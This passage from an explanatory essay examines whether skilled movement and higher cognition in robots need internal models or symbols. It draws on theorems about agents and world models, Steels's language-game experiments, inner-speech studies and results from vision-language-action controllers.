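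Theorem 2 does not show that a walking robot can do without a model, because walking is not a series of immediate goals. A robot that issues a command every 20 milliseconds issues 3,000 in a minute, and a badly placed foot may cause a fall several steps later. The two theorems therefore do not prove Steels's claim, as they would if skilled movement involved only immediate goals and higher cognition involved deep ones.

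Theorem 1 applies only to agents that are competent at a variety of goals, so it does not show that a walking robot needs a model either. The robot usually has one standing goal, to move at a certain speed without falling, and it can be excellent at this while its behavior reveals almost nothing about where other actions would have led. The theorem might apply to a robot hand that could carry out any requested series of grasps, twists and releases, and choose well between alternative series, though most people would call this skilled movement.

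Depth also differs from duration. "Eventually reach room 12" has depth 1, even if the trip takes an hour. Theorem 1 applies only to goals of depth 2 or more, and Theorem 2 covers only the next step, so neither applies to Toto's journeys to a single landmark. The theorems apply to some tasks in both skilled movement and higher cognition, but not to all of either.

### Simpler goals, randomised agents and hidden state

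The goals in the original proof are unlike anything people usually ask of a robot. The goal "at most 12 successes in 25 pushes at the door" covers nearly 17 million different sequences of success and failure, and the agent has to treat them all as acceptable. An agent could be very capable at ordinary tasks without being good at achieving such goals.

Cifuentes showed that much simpler bets between only two series are enough. For example, the robot at the sticky door might choose between opening it r times in a row and failing once. The probability is 0.34 for three successes in a row, 0.24 for four, and 0.30 for a single failure. A perfect robot therefore prefers the successes when r is 3 and the failure when r is 4. From this switch alone, we can tell that the chance of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72. The number of goals the proof needs for each probability grows only in proportion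 to n, and the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

He also extended the result to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent could decide every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would then reveal nothing about the door. It would win half the time, and even the best possible agent can only win every time, so the coin-tosser's δ is at most one half. Any agent that does reliably better must favour the likelier side when the odds are clear enough, and the observer can detect that preference.

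His third extension, which he calls somewhat counterintuitive, covers hidden state. The theorem holds even when the sensors give the same reading everywhere, so that the agent can never find out where it is. This works because the goals have no time limit. After pressing its button, the robot can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door often enough. It only has to choose the right button at the start, and for that it needs to know the odds but not its location.

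Cifuentes points out that this depends heavily on defining the goals by the true states of the world, so that an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent whose sensor readings never changed could be optimal without any information about the world. He also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick. His extension therefore does not show that an agent must keep track of hidden state, as the blind robots on stairs and the robot looking for the cup had to.

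### When an agent must remember

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies agents that bet on what they will observe if they carry out a given series of actions. He requires only that they do well on average over some set of bets, and he allows them to choose at random.

Suppose a robot watches someone put a cup in the left or right drawer, with equal probability, and close both drawers. Someone later moves the cup to the other drawer 10% of the time. The robot sees two closed drawers either way and must bet on whether opening the left one will reveal the cup. If its memory is in the same state whichever drawer the cup went into, it must bet the same way in both cases, so it wins half its bets on average. A robot that remembered the drawer would win 90%, so the forgetful robot falls short of the best possible result by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%.

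This is the same reasoning as in the argument about stairs, and Nayebi turns it into a general bound:

average shortfall ≥ q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

The number γ is how far the chances are from 50%. Here they are 90% and 10%, so γ is 0.4. The number q is how often the evaluation includes a pair of histories that look the same at the end but call for opposite bets, and that the agent's memory fails to distinguish. In the drawer example q is 1, which gives the 44%. If an agent's shortfall is smaller than the bound for a certain kind of memory, its own memory must distinguish more histories than that kind does.

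The theorem improves on the cupboard argument because it does not require a perfect agent. It also answers part of Facchin's objection that the surroundings may supply the missing information. Nayebi compares histories that end with the same observation, and the agent has to bet at once, so it cannot use a note on the drawer to tell the histories apart and must already carry the information that distinguishes them.

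How much an observer can learn about an agent's probabilities depends on the bets offered. In Nayebi's basic version, an agent that is 60% sure makes the same choice as one that is 90% sure, so even perfect betting does not generally reveal the underlying probabilities. The observer can narrow them down by offering a lottery with known odds as the alternative. An agent that prefers its bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one puts its chance of winning between 70% and 80%.

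Some conditions persist for a while and reverse the right choice even though the latest readings are the same. Another result shows that an agent must have some internal state that tracks such conditions to do well under them. The work parameter in Steels's robots, which rose after energy had been scarce, is a simple state of this general kind. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and neither stores unnecessary distinctions in memory, their memories must match apart from the labels.

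These results depend on which bets the agent faces. If no bet depends on which drawer the cup is in, the agent can forget the drawer without loss. A theorem of this form supports the second half of Steels's claim for tasks that depend on particular past events, such as finding a cup that was put in a drawer yesterday. It does not cover higher cognition as a whole, because nobody has specified a set of bets that captures conversation or abstract reasoning.

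### What sort of model the theorems require

"World model" is a loose term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply it to programs that predict the next state, to learned simulators, and to systems that generate future observations and actions together. He adds that one model can learn both to predict and to act. The theorems allow for this, since an observer can extract a table of probabilities from an agent that contains no such table.

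In the extreme case, an agent could be an enormous list giving the right move for every situation and goal. The list would show the robot at the sticky door switching from red to green when k reaches 7, but no entry would contain the number 0.7. This agent would fully satisfy Theorem 1 without planning, since it only looks up its next move. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

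Theorem 1 shows that every agent with the required competence needs certain information, in the earlier sense of needed rather than only present or used. The agent also uses this information, unlike some of what a probe may find, because the observer recovers it from the agent's choices. But "information" is the loosest of the definitions of representation, and Ramsey and his critics would disagree about whether the enormous list represents the door.

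Theorem 1 does not show that the information is inside the agent. If a notice beside the door gave the door's success rate and the robot read it before each bet, the robot's choices would reveal the 70% just as clearly. The notice would be an external representation, so the theorem does not prove that the robot needs an internal one. Nayebi's memory theorem is better evidence on this point because it rules out such help.

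Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build agents with explicit models, since a general agent cannot avoid learning one. An engineer who sides with Brooks could instead conclude that if any sufficiently capable agent acquires the information anyway, designers may not need to supply a separate model and can train the agent on varied goals. The theorem is compatible with both approaches. It is harder to reconcile with Brooks's stronger hope that his approach would cover all of intelligence, unless the partial models he allowed can grow to include whatever the agent's goals depend on.

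None of the theorems requires symbols inside the agent, since the agent could store the probabilities across thousands of connection strengths. But Richens and Cifuentes do use symbols to state the agent's goals, which they write as formulas in temporal logic with terms for "next", "eventually" and "or". They assume the agent responds correctly to each formula, and don't explain how a physical robot could take one in and connect its terms with doors, buttons and pushes.

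## Symbols that begin between agents

Richens and Cifuentes could write their agents' goals as formulas because people had already decided what the formulas meant. Robots that develop their own symbols need another way to connect those symbols to the world, and to talk to one another, they must all do so in much the same way. Steels thought that robots could both form these connections and bring them into agreement by talking to one another.

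His proposal reverses the order that symbolic AI assumed, in which a robot has internal symbols first and may later put some of them into words. Steels points out that "representation" originally meant a physical thing, such as a picture, a sculpture or a sentence, and acquired its purely internal sense more recently, through logic and early AI. He argues that internal representations "follow or co-evolve with" external ones. If they follow, people must make words and pictures before they can think with them, whereas if the two kinds co-evolve, each may help the other develop from the start.

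### The path across the lawn

Steels imagines a square lawn on a university campus, with buildings at two opposite corners. The official path goes round the edge, but people cut across the middle. The grass wears thin where they walk, and the worn strip attracts more walkers, who wear it down further. Eventually the gardener may give in and cover the strip with gravel, so that even a newcomer can see which way to go.

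For Steels, the worn strip is already a simple representation. It is a physical thing that organises what people do, and earlier walkers communicate through it with later ones they never meet. It also records where people have walked, though only for someone who can recognise it as a path.

A river also wears a channel, which then guides more water. Steels denies that the river bed is a representation, because physical forces alone explain why the water flows there. On his account, a physical structure becomes a representation only when an agent categorises it and uses the result to choose an action. Walkers do this when they see the worn strip as the way across and follow it.

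His next example fits this rule less well. Traffic police who want drivers to turn left can block the road to the right, put up a sign with a crossed-out arrow, or hang a notice with the words "left turn only". Steels treats the roadblock as a representation, like the path. But a concrete barrier would also stop a runaway lorry with nobody at the wheel, so it works partly like a river bank. The notice works only on drivers who know what it means. Because its meaning is a convention, it is also much easier to put up and change.

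Steels's notion of representation is broader than Haugeland's notion of a stand-in for something absent. The path in Steels's example guides people across a lawn that is right in front of them, so it need not stand for anything absent. The example explains how a shared convention can arise without a designer, but people need something more before they can use a convention to deal with something absent, such as yesterday's cup.

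### Children who talk to themselves

Steels's main evidence that external representations come first is the link between drawing, pretend play and language in child development, which he takes from Piaget. He adds that a child's failure to make and understand such representations is an early sign of intellectual disability, and suggests that making them may therefore drive mental development. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that a child whose development is slow in general will be late with all of these skills.

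In 1934, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave a more specific account of how speech could move inward. Children first use language with other people. At preschool age they often talk to themselves out loud while working on something difficult, and later this private speech becomes silent. Later research supports many parts of this account and suggests that inner speech helps people focus, switch between tasks and remember things, although the results on sorting things into categories are mixed. Inner speech can also be much more abbreviated than ordinary talk.

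This evidence strongly supports the idea that silent verbal thinking grows out of conversation, but not that every internal representation does. Some adults probably have no inner speech, although current methods cannot reliably identify them. If such people can plan a holiday, planning does not require inner speech. Scrub jays also remember where they hid a worm, although they have no public symbols to internalize.

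Researchers also disagree about whether children need words to form concepts. As Steels and Belpaeme (2005) report in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, some hold that children acquire words and concepts together, while others think that concepts are innate or that children learn them before the words. This is hard to settle with children, because nobody can raise a comparison group without language, but experimenters can make the equivalent comparison with artificial agents.

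### How a language game works

Steels's experiments consist of language games, a term he took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A language game is a scripted exchange in which one agent tries to direct another's attention with a word and both adjust afterwards. In the version that Steels and Belpaeme used, the guessing game, the agents start without any words or categories. Each game has six steps:

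1. Two agents see the same scene, for example four coloured chips. The speaker chooses one chip as the topic without revealing which.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic and none of the other chips. If it has none, the game fails and the speaker adds a category or adjusts an old one.
3. The speaker says the word that has the highest score for this category. If it has no word yet, it makes one up from random syllables and gives it a score of 0.5.
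4. The hearer finds the category with the highest score for that word and points to the chip that fits it best.
5. If the hearer picks the wrong chip or does not know the word, the speaker points to the topic. A hearer that did not know the word links it, with a score of 0.5, to a category that distinguishes the topic, and creates that category if necessary.
6. After a success, both agents raise the score of the link they used by 0.1 and lower competing links by 0.1. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used by 0.1.

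Because of the second step, the agents must do more than name objects. If every mushroom on the table is yellow, "yellow" correctly describes the one the speaker wants but doesn't help the hearer find it. The agents therefore develop finer categories only when they need them to tell the objects around them apart.

As an illustration, agents A, B and C all have a category for red. A has invented the word "bolu" for it, B has invented "tami", and C has no word. In this simplified version, each success also lowers the rival word's score in both agents that took part.

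| Game | What happens | A's scores | B's scores | C's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | bolu 0.5 | tami 0.5 | none |
| 1 | A says "bolu" to C, who does not know it | bolu 0.4 | tami 0.5 | bolu 0.5 |
| 2 | C says "bolu" to A, who understands | bolu 0.5 | tami 0.5 | bolu 0.6 |
| 3 | A says "bolu" to C, who understands | bolu 0.6 | tami 0.5 | bolu 0.7 |
| 4 | B says "tami" to C, who does not know it | bolu 0.6 | tami 0.4 | bolu 0.7, tami 0.5 |
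| 5 | C says "bolu" to B, who does not know it | bolu 0.6 | bolu 0.5, tami 0.4 | bolu 0.6, tami 0.5 |
| 6 | B says "bolu" to A, who understands | bolu 0.7 | bolu 0.6, tami 0.3 | bolu 0.6, tami 0.5 |

By game 6, B has a higher score for "bolu" than for its own invention, so it switches. C still understands "tami" but no longer has a reason to say it, and each further success with "bolu" lowers C's score for "tami". "Bolu" was not a better word, and "tami" would have won in the same way if B had played the first three games with C and the fourth with A. The process resembles the wearing of the path, because using a word successfully leads to more use. Steels and Belpaeme compare it to ants that lay scent on their way back from food, which attracts more ants to the same trail.

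### Lego robots and camera heads

Steels and Vogt (1997), in *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, tried language games on the Lego robots from the energy experiments in Brussels. The robots had no cameras, so getting two of them to attend to the same thing took a lot of engineering. One robot approached the other by following its infrared light, and they turned to face each other. Each then spun in a full circle while recording its sensor readings, and registered an object wherever the left and right sensors of a pair gave the same reading. To point, the speaker turned towards its topic. The hearer counted the infrared beams that swept past to estimate which direction the speaker was facing.

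In this game, unlike the guessing game, the speaker pointed to the topic before speaking, so the hearer only had to check whether the word fitted. The robots formed categories by dividing each sensor's range into smaller ranges whenever the existing ones could not distinguish the topic from the other objects. In one game, three objects gave readings of 0, 156 and 0 on the same channel, so a reading above zero was enough to pick out the second object.

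The robots set up a game about 75% of the time and played three or slightly more per minute. After 45 games they agreed on the surrounding scene 88.5% of the time, but they recognised each other as the topic only 31% of the time and did worse with other objects. One robot used a word for itself that the other had linked to its readings of that robot. However, the second robot had linked the word to seven meanings, including itself. The two physical robots had therefore begun to ground a shared vocabulary, but it was not yet reliable after 45 games.

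Steels then switched to cameras. *The origins of syntax in visually grounded robotic agents* (Steels, 1998) describes two camera heads that could turn and tilt to watch a scene. Software picked out patches of the image and measured features such as their position, size and brightness. For instance, an agent could split the brightness scale in the middle to get categories that an English speaker might call "light" and "dark".

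In the larger Talking Heads experiment, the cameras faced a whiteboard with geometric shapes on it. The thousands of agents were software, and each used a camera only while it was playing. Steels (2003) reports in *Evolving grounded communication for robots* that the agents played close to half a million guessing games. They typically used several words for the same meaning until one became dominant, as in the example above. Nobody had programmed in a vocabulary or categories, and no agent could inspect another's memory.

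People provided the shapes, the image-processing software and the script of the game. Steels lists the origin of the games and most of grammar as unsolved problems.

### Colour categories with and without words

The colour simulations of Steels and Belpaeme give the clearest comparison between learning with and without language. They used ten agents and 1,269 chips from the Munsell collection, a standard set of colour samples. Each agent described a chip by three numbers, for lightness, red versus green, and yellow versus blue. A colour category was a small network of units, each of which responded most strongly to one particular colour:

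z(x) = exp(−½ Σ ((x<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>) / σ)²)

Here x<sub>i</sub> are the chip's three numbers, m<sub>i</sub> are those of the unit's central colour, and σ is 10. The response is 1 for a chip of the central colour, about 0.61 for a chip 10 units away and about 0.14 for one 20 units away. For each category, the agent calculated a weighted sum of the units' responses, and it put the chip in the category with the highest sum. Successful use increased a category's weights, while all weights slowly decayed, so a category's boundaries could shift over many games.

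In the condition without words, each agent only had to find a category that distinguished one chip from three others. The agents eventually succeeded almost every time, but they used different categories. In the condition with words, they also played the guessing game, and communication succeeded in up to 90% of games. Steels and Belpaeme also simulated evolution, in which agents inherited their categories with random changes and the more successful half survived each generation.

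The table shows the average distance between agents' sets of categories in five populations for each condition. A distance of zero would mean the sets were identical.

| How the agents got their categories | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without words | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
| Learning with words | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |
| Simulated evolution without words | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.67 to 6.26 |

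The measure is rough, since it tends to fall when agents have more categories, but the gap between the first two rows is very large. Words made the agents' categories more alike within each population. Separate populations still settled on different categories, so the chips and the agents' shared colour vision did not determine a single set of categories.

The last row complicates Steels's argument because it shows that agents can come to share categories without exchanging words. Steels and Belpaeme prefer language for robots because evolution takes many generations to respond to a change in the surroundings. That is a good practical reason to use language, but language is not the only way to align categories.

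They also tested whether real-world colours would be enough to give agents the same categories. When a standard clustering program extracted categories from photographs of natural or urban scenes, the categories still differed between agents, but only about half as much as with evenly distributed colours.

Some commentators objected that the agents, unlike people, all had identical colour vision. Joris Bleys later repeated the simulation with 20 agents whose colour vision varied at random. They learned to communicate about as well as agents with identical vision, although their categories differed twice as much (a distance of 6.45 instead of 3.18). Agents can therefore communicate successfully with a word even when their internal states for it differ substantially.

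### A robot dog learns three names

In another experiment, described by Steels in *Social Language Learning*, a person took the place of one of the agents and taught an AIBO, Sony's dog-like robot, the names of three toys: a red ball, a small robot dog called Poo-Chi, and Smiley. The person said "look", made sure the robot was attending to the toy, and named it. If the word was new, the robot repeated it as a question and, once the person confirmed it, stored the word with its current camera view. When the robot later had to name a toy, it used the word stored with the most similar view.

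In four sessions that each started from nothing, the robot gave the right name 80% to 85% of the time, including the period when it was still learning. In one session it was right about the ball 92% of the time but about Poo-Chi only 66% of the time. The robot's built-in ability to track red objects made it easier for the person and the robot to attend to the ball together.

Frédéric Kaplan, who worked with Steels, then gave 164 of the robot's pictures to a program that finds natural groups without using any names. It found eight, and the largest contained 20 pictures of Poo-Chi, 24 of the ball and 25 of Smiley. The program was probably grouping the pictures by lighting and background. Even when Kaplan named each group after its most common toy, only 47% of the pictures were in a group with the right name.

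Steels concludes that without the influence of language, a learning program cannot acquire the concepts that communication requires. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than he implies, because the robot received the correct names and the grouping program did not. A fairer comparison would give a passive learner the same pictures with the same names. His argument that interaction improves the data is better. The person checked that the robot was looking at the toy, whereas a robot wandering alone would collect many pictures that show no toy clearly.

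### Do the games presuppose internal representations?

Steels and Belpaeme describe a chicken-and-egg problem. Agents seem to need a shared category before they can name it, so it is unclear how naming could help to shape the category. A critic can also object to Steels's idea that representations begin outside the agent, because internal representations seem to have to come first. An agent must categorise the topic, store words and keep scores to play a language game. Even the path across the lawn, on Steels's own account, is a representation only for walkers who can categorise it.

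Steels and Belpaeme reply that words and categories develop together. A hearer that meets an unknown word may form a new category for it, and a speaker with a new category may invent a word for it. Success in a game then strengthens both the category and its link to the word. Their simulations show that this works even when agents start with no words or categories. They add that learning the categories first and the words afterwards would not work, because agents that learn alone end up with categories too different for communication.

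The reply explains how categories can become shared, but it does not show that internal representations depend on external ones. In the simulation without words, every agent formed categories good enough for its own purposes, and Steels and Belpaeme accept that this can happen without language. Steels supposes that there are "probably millions of concepts" in movement, social interaction and emotion that never receive a name. In the guessing game, a speaker that invents a word stores it in memory before saying it to anyone. The experiments therefore support the claim that the two kinds of representation co-evolve, but not the claim that internal ones only follow external ones.

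How damaging this is depends on what counts as a representation. A colour category responds to a chip in view, so it is a detector. Bechtel would call it a representation because the agent uses it to choose a word, while Ramsey might call it a relay. A stored word is closer to a symbolic representation, since it is a separate token linked to the world. Steels could say that agents need detectors before they can communicate but acquire grounded symbols by communicating. This version fits both the experiments and his view that skilled movement needs no symbols, because simple robots already had detectors.

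Another objection is that the agents need other abilities too, such as shared attention, which Steels and Belpaeme admit they take for granted. Shared attention is an enormous problem on real robots, because it can require an agent to follow another's gaze and guess what the other intends. If those abilities need internal representations, the agents must already have more inside them than a few detectors when the games begin.

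Critics also doubt that the games resemble the way children learn. Vogt and Smith proposed that learners could work out a word's meaning by comparing the situations in which they hear it, without feedback on whether communication succeeded. Steels and Belpaeme reply that the feedback they assume is practical and doesn't require anyone to correct a child's vocabulary. For example, a mother who asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll will try again. They also report that real robots that learned only by comparing situations formed categories, but these were not similar enough from one robot to another for the robots to communicate.

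### From talking to thinking

In 1998 Steels expected that agents could use their meanings for planning, cooperation and problem solving once language had made those meanings complex enough. In *Intelligence with Representation*, he acknowledged that the experiments were "only the first part of the story". To reproduce what happens in children, agents would have to apply the words they had developed to other tasks, such as planning, thinking and memory.

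In the guessing game, the speaker and the hearer are both looking at the topic, so they never use words to deal with something absent. That use of words matters most for the claim that higher cognition needs representations. An agent with words for "red" and "left" has no procedure for noting that the red cup went into the left cupboard. But agents that take turns as speaker and hearer already have much of what such a procedure requires. One of them could say "red, left" to itself as the door closes, keep the words, and respond to them the next morning as if another agent had just spoken.

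Recent experiments mostly build inner speech directly into the agent, without a conversation between agents first. OIST's *AI learns better when it talks to itself* reports a study by Jeffrey Queißer and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, published in *Neural Computation*. They simulated tasks in which a system had to reproduce a pattern or reverse its order. The Brighter Side of News, in *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans*, adds that the system was a recurrent network that received a pattern over time and then a goal expressed in language.

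Systems with several working-memory slots, which store pieces of information temporarily, generalised better on these tasks. The researchers then trained the system to "mumble" to itself a certain number of times. According to OIST, this further improved performance, particularly when the system had to handle several tasks or carry out many steps.

The tasks suit the question because a system that has to reverse a pattern must retain it until it has finished. The result suggests that self-directed speech can improve a system's use of its memory. But the system also relied on the slots, so the speech supplemented another internal store rather than replacing it. The researchers also added the mumbling to the training themselves, whereas in Steels's theory it must grow out of communication with others. And the experiments were simulations, which the team has not yet extended to the noisy conditions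 a physical robot would face.

An earlier simulation, *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition* (2022), drew on Vygotsky's ideas and the psychology of private speech. Its agents talked to themselves, which let them answer questions about a new object without direct experience of it. This is closer to what Steels hoped for, because speech helped with a task other than talking to a partner.

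Inner speech can also guide the choice of actions. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), which also builds on Vygotsky, an agent turns its observation s into a compact code z that represents inner speech, and then chooses an action from both:

z = f(s), a = g(s, z)

The mapping f has a random element, so the same observation can lead to different inner speech and so different behaviour. This may help an agent imitate people who act in varied ways. But the inner speech z depends only on the observation s and chance, so it cannot add information about the past that is missing from s, such as facts about yesterday's cup. An agent therefore also needs memory. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot design whose planning layer includes inner speech and a separate module that keeps a lasting record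 of the interaction.

Some of what engineers call inner speech does not contribute to a robot's thinking. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) studied how hearing a robot's inner speech affected people's trust in it. The researchers simplified an earlier design so that each event triggered one stored sentence, which the robot said aloud. A robot could produce such sentences without using them to decide anything.

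In *Rethinking inner speech through linguistic active inference*, Yao (2025) proposes that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and that inner speech extends these predictions beyond immediate experience to absent things, because words can refer to other times and places and combine into new predictions. On this view, language adds to an existing predictive system. That is compatible with co-evolution, but it gives no reason to think that all internal representation starts as speech.

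A more direct test of Steels's proposal would connect the two lines of work. One group of robots could play language games until they shared words for the colours of several cupboards, while another group practised telling the colours apart for just as long without words. Both groups would then learn to find a cup that someone had hidden the day before. If Steels is right, the robots with words should learn faster, at least once they can store a word and respond to it later. The experimenters could also swap a robot's stored word for the blue cupboard overnight with its word for the green one. If the robot was using the word to remember, it should go to the green cupboard in the morning.

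## Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Most robots that follow instructions today learn words from text that people wrote, whereas the agents in Steels's experiments built their vocabularies from nothing over a series of games. These robots' controllers are usually *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Engineers start with a network already trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks under human control. These models are relevant to both parts of the claim because one system must handle language and skilled movement.

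### From a sentence to a movement

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, built a typical example. Suppose its instruction is "put the red block in the bowl". The controller goes through four steps:

1. It divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with each piece of the instruction.
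2. A vision-language model combines these lists over many layers, so the numbers for "red block" come to depend on the patches that show the block.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts with random numbers in place of the next eight movements. It adjusts them in four rounds, drawing on the vision-language model's activity.
4. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

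The action expert starts from random numbers because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the arm into the obstacle. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε,

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to output the direction from the noise to the movement, a − ε. When the robot is running, the network starts from pure noise and goes a quarter of the way in each round. If the noise happens to be −2 cm and the right movement is 4 cm, the direction is 6 cm, and the four rounds give −0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4 cm. In practice the network estimates the direction afresh each time.

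OpenVLA, a well-known model from 2024, divides the range of each movement into bins and outputs the bins as if they were words (Dao, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026, *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA*). Many newer models output continuous movements instead, so a robot can follow instructions in words without using word-like tokens for its movements.

Roboticists often call these models reactive. Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, describe them as "reactive models with no explicit model of the real world". Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, report that purely reactive versions often struggle with long tasks and with errors that build up. The label may seem odd for a network trained on so much human language, but it concerns what the network receives while it is running. In a standard model, the next eight movements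 depend only on the current images o<sub>t</sub> and the instruction c, apart from the random starting numbers:

(a<sub>t</sub>, …, a<sub>t+7</sub>) = π(o<sub>t</sub>, c)

Language training stores a lot of general information about blocks and bowls in the network's weights. But the weights stay fixed while the robot runs, so they cannot record what happened a minute ago.

The instruction partly makes up for this. A person's wish is hidden state, because no camera can show which block they want, but the software supplies the instruction again with every new picture. In the example of yesterday's cup and the eight identical cupboards, a standard model could only guess where the cup was, unless the person asked for "the cup in the third cupboard". The person would then be the one remembering the location, and the robot would be relying on an external representation.

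### Slow reasoning and fast movement

Large networks are slow, so many designs pair a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction with a faster part that controls movement. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a large vision-language model produces a list of numbers that steers a smaller movement network. Dao and colleagues call this list a latent action plan. π<sub>0.5</sub>, from the company Physical Intelligence, links the two parts more closely by letting the movement part draw on the vision-language part at every layer.

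Other systems connect the two parts with sentences. A high-level model writes "pick up the cup", and a low-level policy carries it out. *RoboThink* (2026) points out that the high-level model can affect the movement only through instructions that the low-level policy has learned to follow. If the gripper is too far to the left and the low-level policy has never learned "a bit to the right", the high-level model can't correct the position. *RoboThink* therefore sends the reasoning part's feedback through a separate channel that only the movement part reads.

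Designs of this kind support Steels's claim that thinking uses symbols and movement doesn't, but less than they appear to. Engineers would want to separate slow and fast computation even if representations had nothing to do with it. In GR00T N1, the plan that the slow part passes to the fast part also isn't made of words, so a robot can get from an instruction to a movement without an intermediate sentence.

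*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues that language is too coarse for controlling movement, because one written step can cover many short runs of actions. For example, if a robot issues 20 commands a second in runs of eight, a four-second reach takes ten runs, and "reach for the cup" describes all ten equally well. The paper proposes that the model instead produce continuous "thoughts", which are lists of numbers, before acting and use them as shared context for its movements. If such states also replaced written reasoning on harder tasks, that would be evidence against a need for symbols in higher cognition, but not against a need for representations.

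### Adding prediction to one controller

Many laboratories have tried to make these models less reactive by training them to predict what the cameras will show next. Their results are hard to compare because each uses a different base network and trains it to predict something different. Ma and colleagues therefore kept the base network and training procedure the same and compared an action-only version with four predictive ones.

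The prediction targets came from a separate image network that stayed fixed. It turned the camera images from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps later into lists of numbers z, and the model had to produce a matching list ẑ. Training minimised

action error + 0.1 × (1 − cos(ẑ, z))

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The four versions differ in how the prediction reaches the action expert:

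- *Alignment* trains the vision-language model's own activity to match the future images. The engineers then remove the predictor, which leaves exactly the same design as the action-only version.
- *Future queries* are 16 extra slots in the input that learn to summarise the future. The action expert can read them.
- *The future expert* is a parallel network whose activity the action expert reads at every layer.
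- *The external predictor* is a separate network that gives the action expert a finished prediction.

Ma and colleagues tested these on several sets of tasks. LIBERO consists of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Plus varies details of them such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. The long tasks come from RoboTwin, a simulation with two arms, and take more than 300 steps to demonstrate. In DOMINO, the objects keep moving across the table. The real-robot tests used one arm and four tasks, with 40 attempts at each. The results table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

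| Version | Standard LIBERO | Altered LIBERO | Long tasks | Moving objects | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 96.7 | 71.8 | 30.7 | 10.6 | 45.0 |
| Alignment | 98.6 | 74.1 | 48.8 | 11.9 | 58.8 |
| Future queries | 97.6 | 72.9 | 57.0 | 13.5 | 56.3 |
| Future expert | 97.9 | 76.2 | 52.9 | 15.5 | 73.8 |
| External predictor | 98.2 | 74.7 | 47.2 | 15.1 | 67.5 |

The action-only version does so well on the standard tasks that adding prediction can improve it only a little. This result is good evidence for the cautious half of Steels's claim, and it shows that a controller with no memory and no training in prediction can do a wide range of grasping and placing.

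The future expert gained 4.4 points on the altered tasks. The same enlarged network scored 73.6% with no prediction target and 74.0% when it learned to match the present image instead of future ones, so learning to predict accounts for a little over two points of the gain. The future expert reached 77.8%, the best result on these tasks, when a different image network supplied the targets.

The gains were largest on the long tasks, at 16.5 to 26.3 points, compared with 5.5 to 8.6 on short ones. When stacking three blocks, for instance, the action-only version succeeded in 7% of attempts and the predictive versions in 24% to 37%. The difference between long and short tasks could arise largely because improvements at each stage compound, so the larger gains don't by themselves show that long tasks need an internal representation of the future. A robot that completes each stage with probability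 0.82 finishes a six-stage task 30% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.91 increases that to 57%, a gain of 27 points, but adds only 16 points on a two-stage task. The robot can also see from a half-built stack what to do next, so it need not remember how far it has got.

Moving objects test prediction better because the robot has to reach for where an object will be. In the real robot's two tasks with moving tomatoes, the future expert succeeded in 65.0% of attempts and the action-only version in 28.8%. Alignment, which adds nothing to the controller at run time, reached only 36.3%. In simulation, even the best version failed in more than 80% of attempts. One likely reason is that every version acts only on the current image, which does not show how fast an object is moving. A short memory might reveal speed better than a prediction from one image.

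Prediction also made some robots perform worse. When Ma and colleagues added alignment to π<sub>0.5</sub>, which had already learned from a large amount of robot data, its success on RoboTwin fell from 69.1% to 63.6%. When they cut the weight of the prediction error to a tenth, success fell less, but it still fell. They suggest that the new target distorted what the network had learned earlier. The future expert, which keeps prediction in a separate network, raised the same model's score to 71.3%.

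Future queries reduced success from 84.9% to 70.1% when the model was trained on only a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations. On short RoboTwin tasks in altered scenes, three of the four predictive versions did slightly worse than the action-only version. Brooks's remark that models get in the way seems right for some short tasks, where the current view is enough and a poor prediction only adds noise.

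### Predicting in training and predicting while acting

The alignment results make it unclear whether a robot needs to predict anything while it acts. The aligned controller has the same design and speed as the action-only one, but it succeeded in 48.8% of the long tasks, compared with 30.7% for the action-only controller. Learning to predict must have changed its weights in a way that helped it choose actions. Dao and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small controller to match the internal activity of a much larger world model. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 95.3% to 97.9%, with nothing added to the finished controller. On a harder set of humanoid tasks, the gain was 2.3 points, about as large as the variation between test runs.

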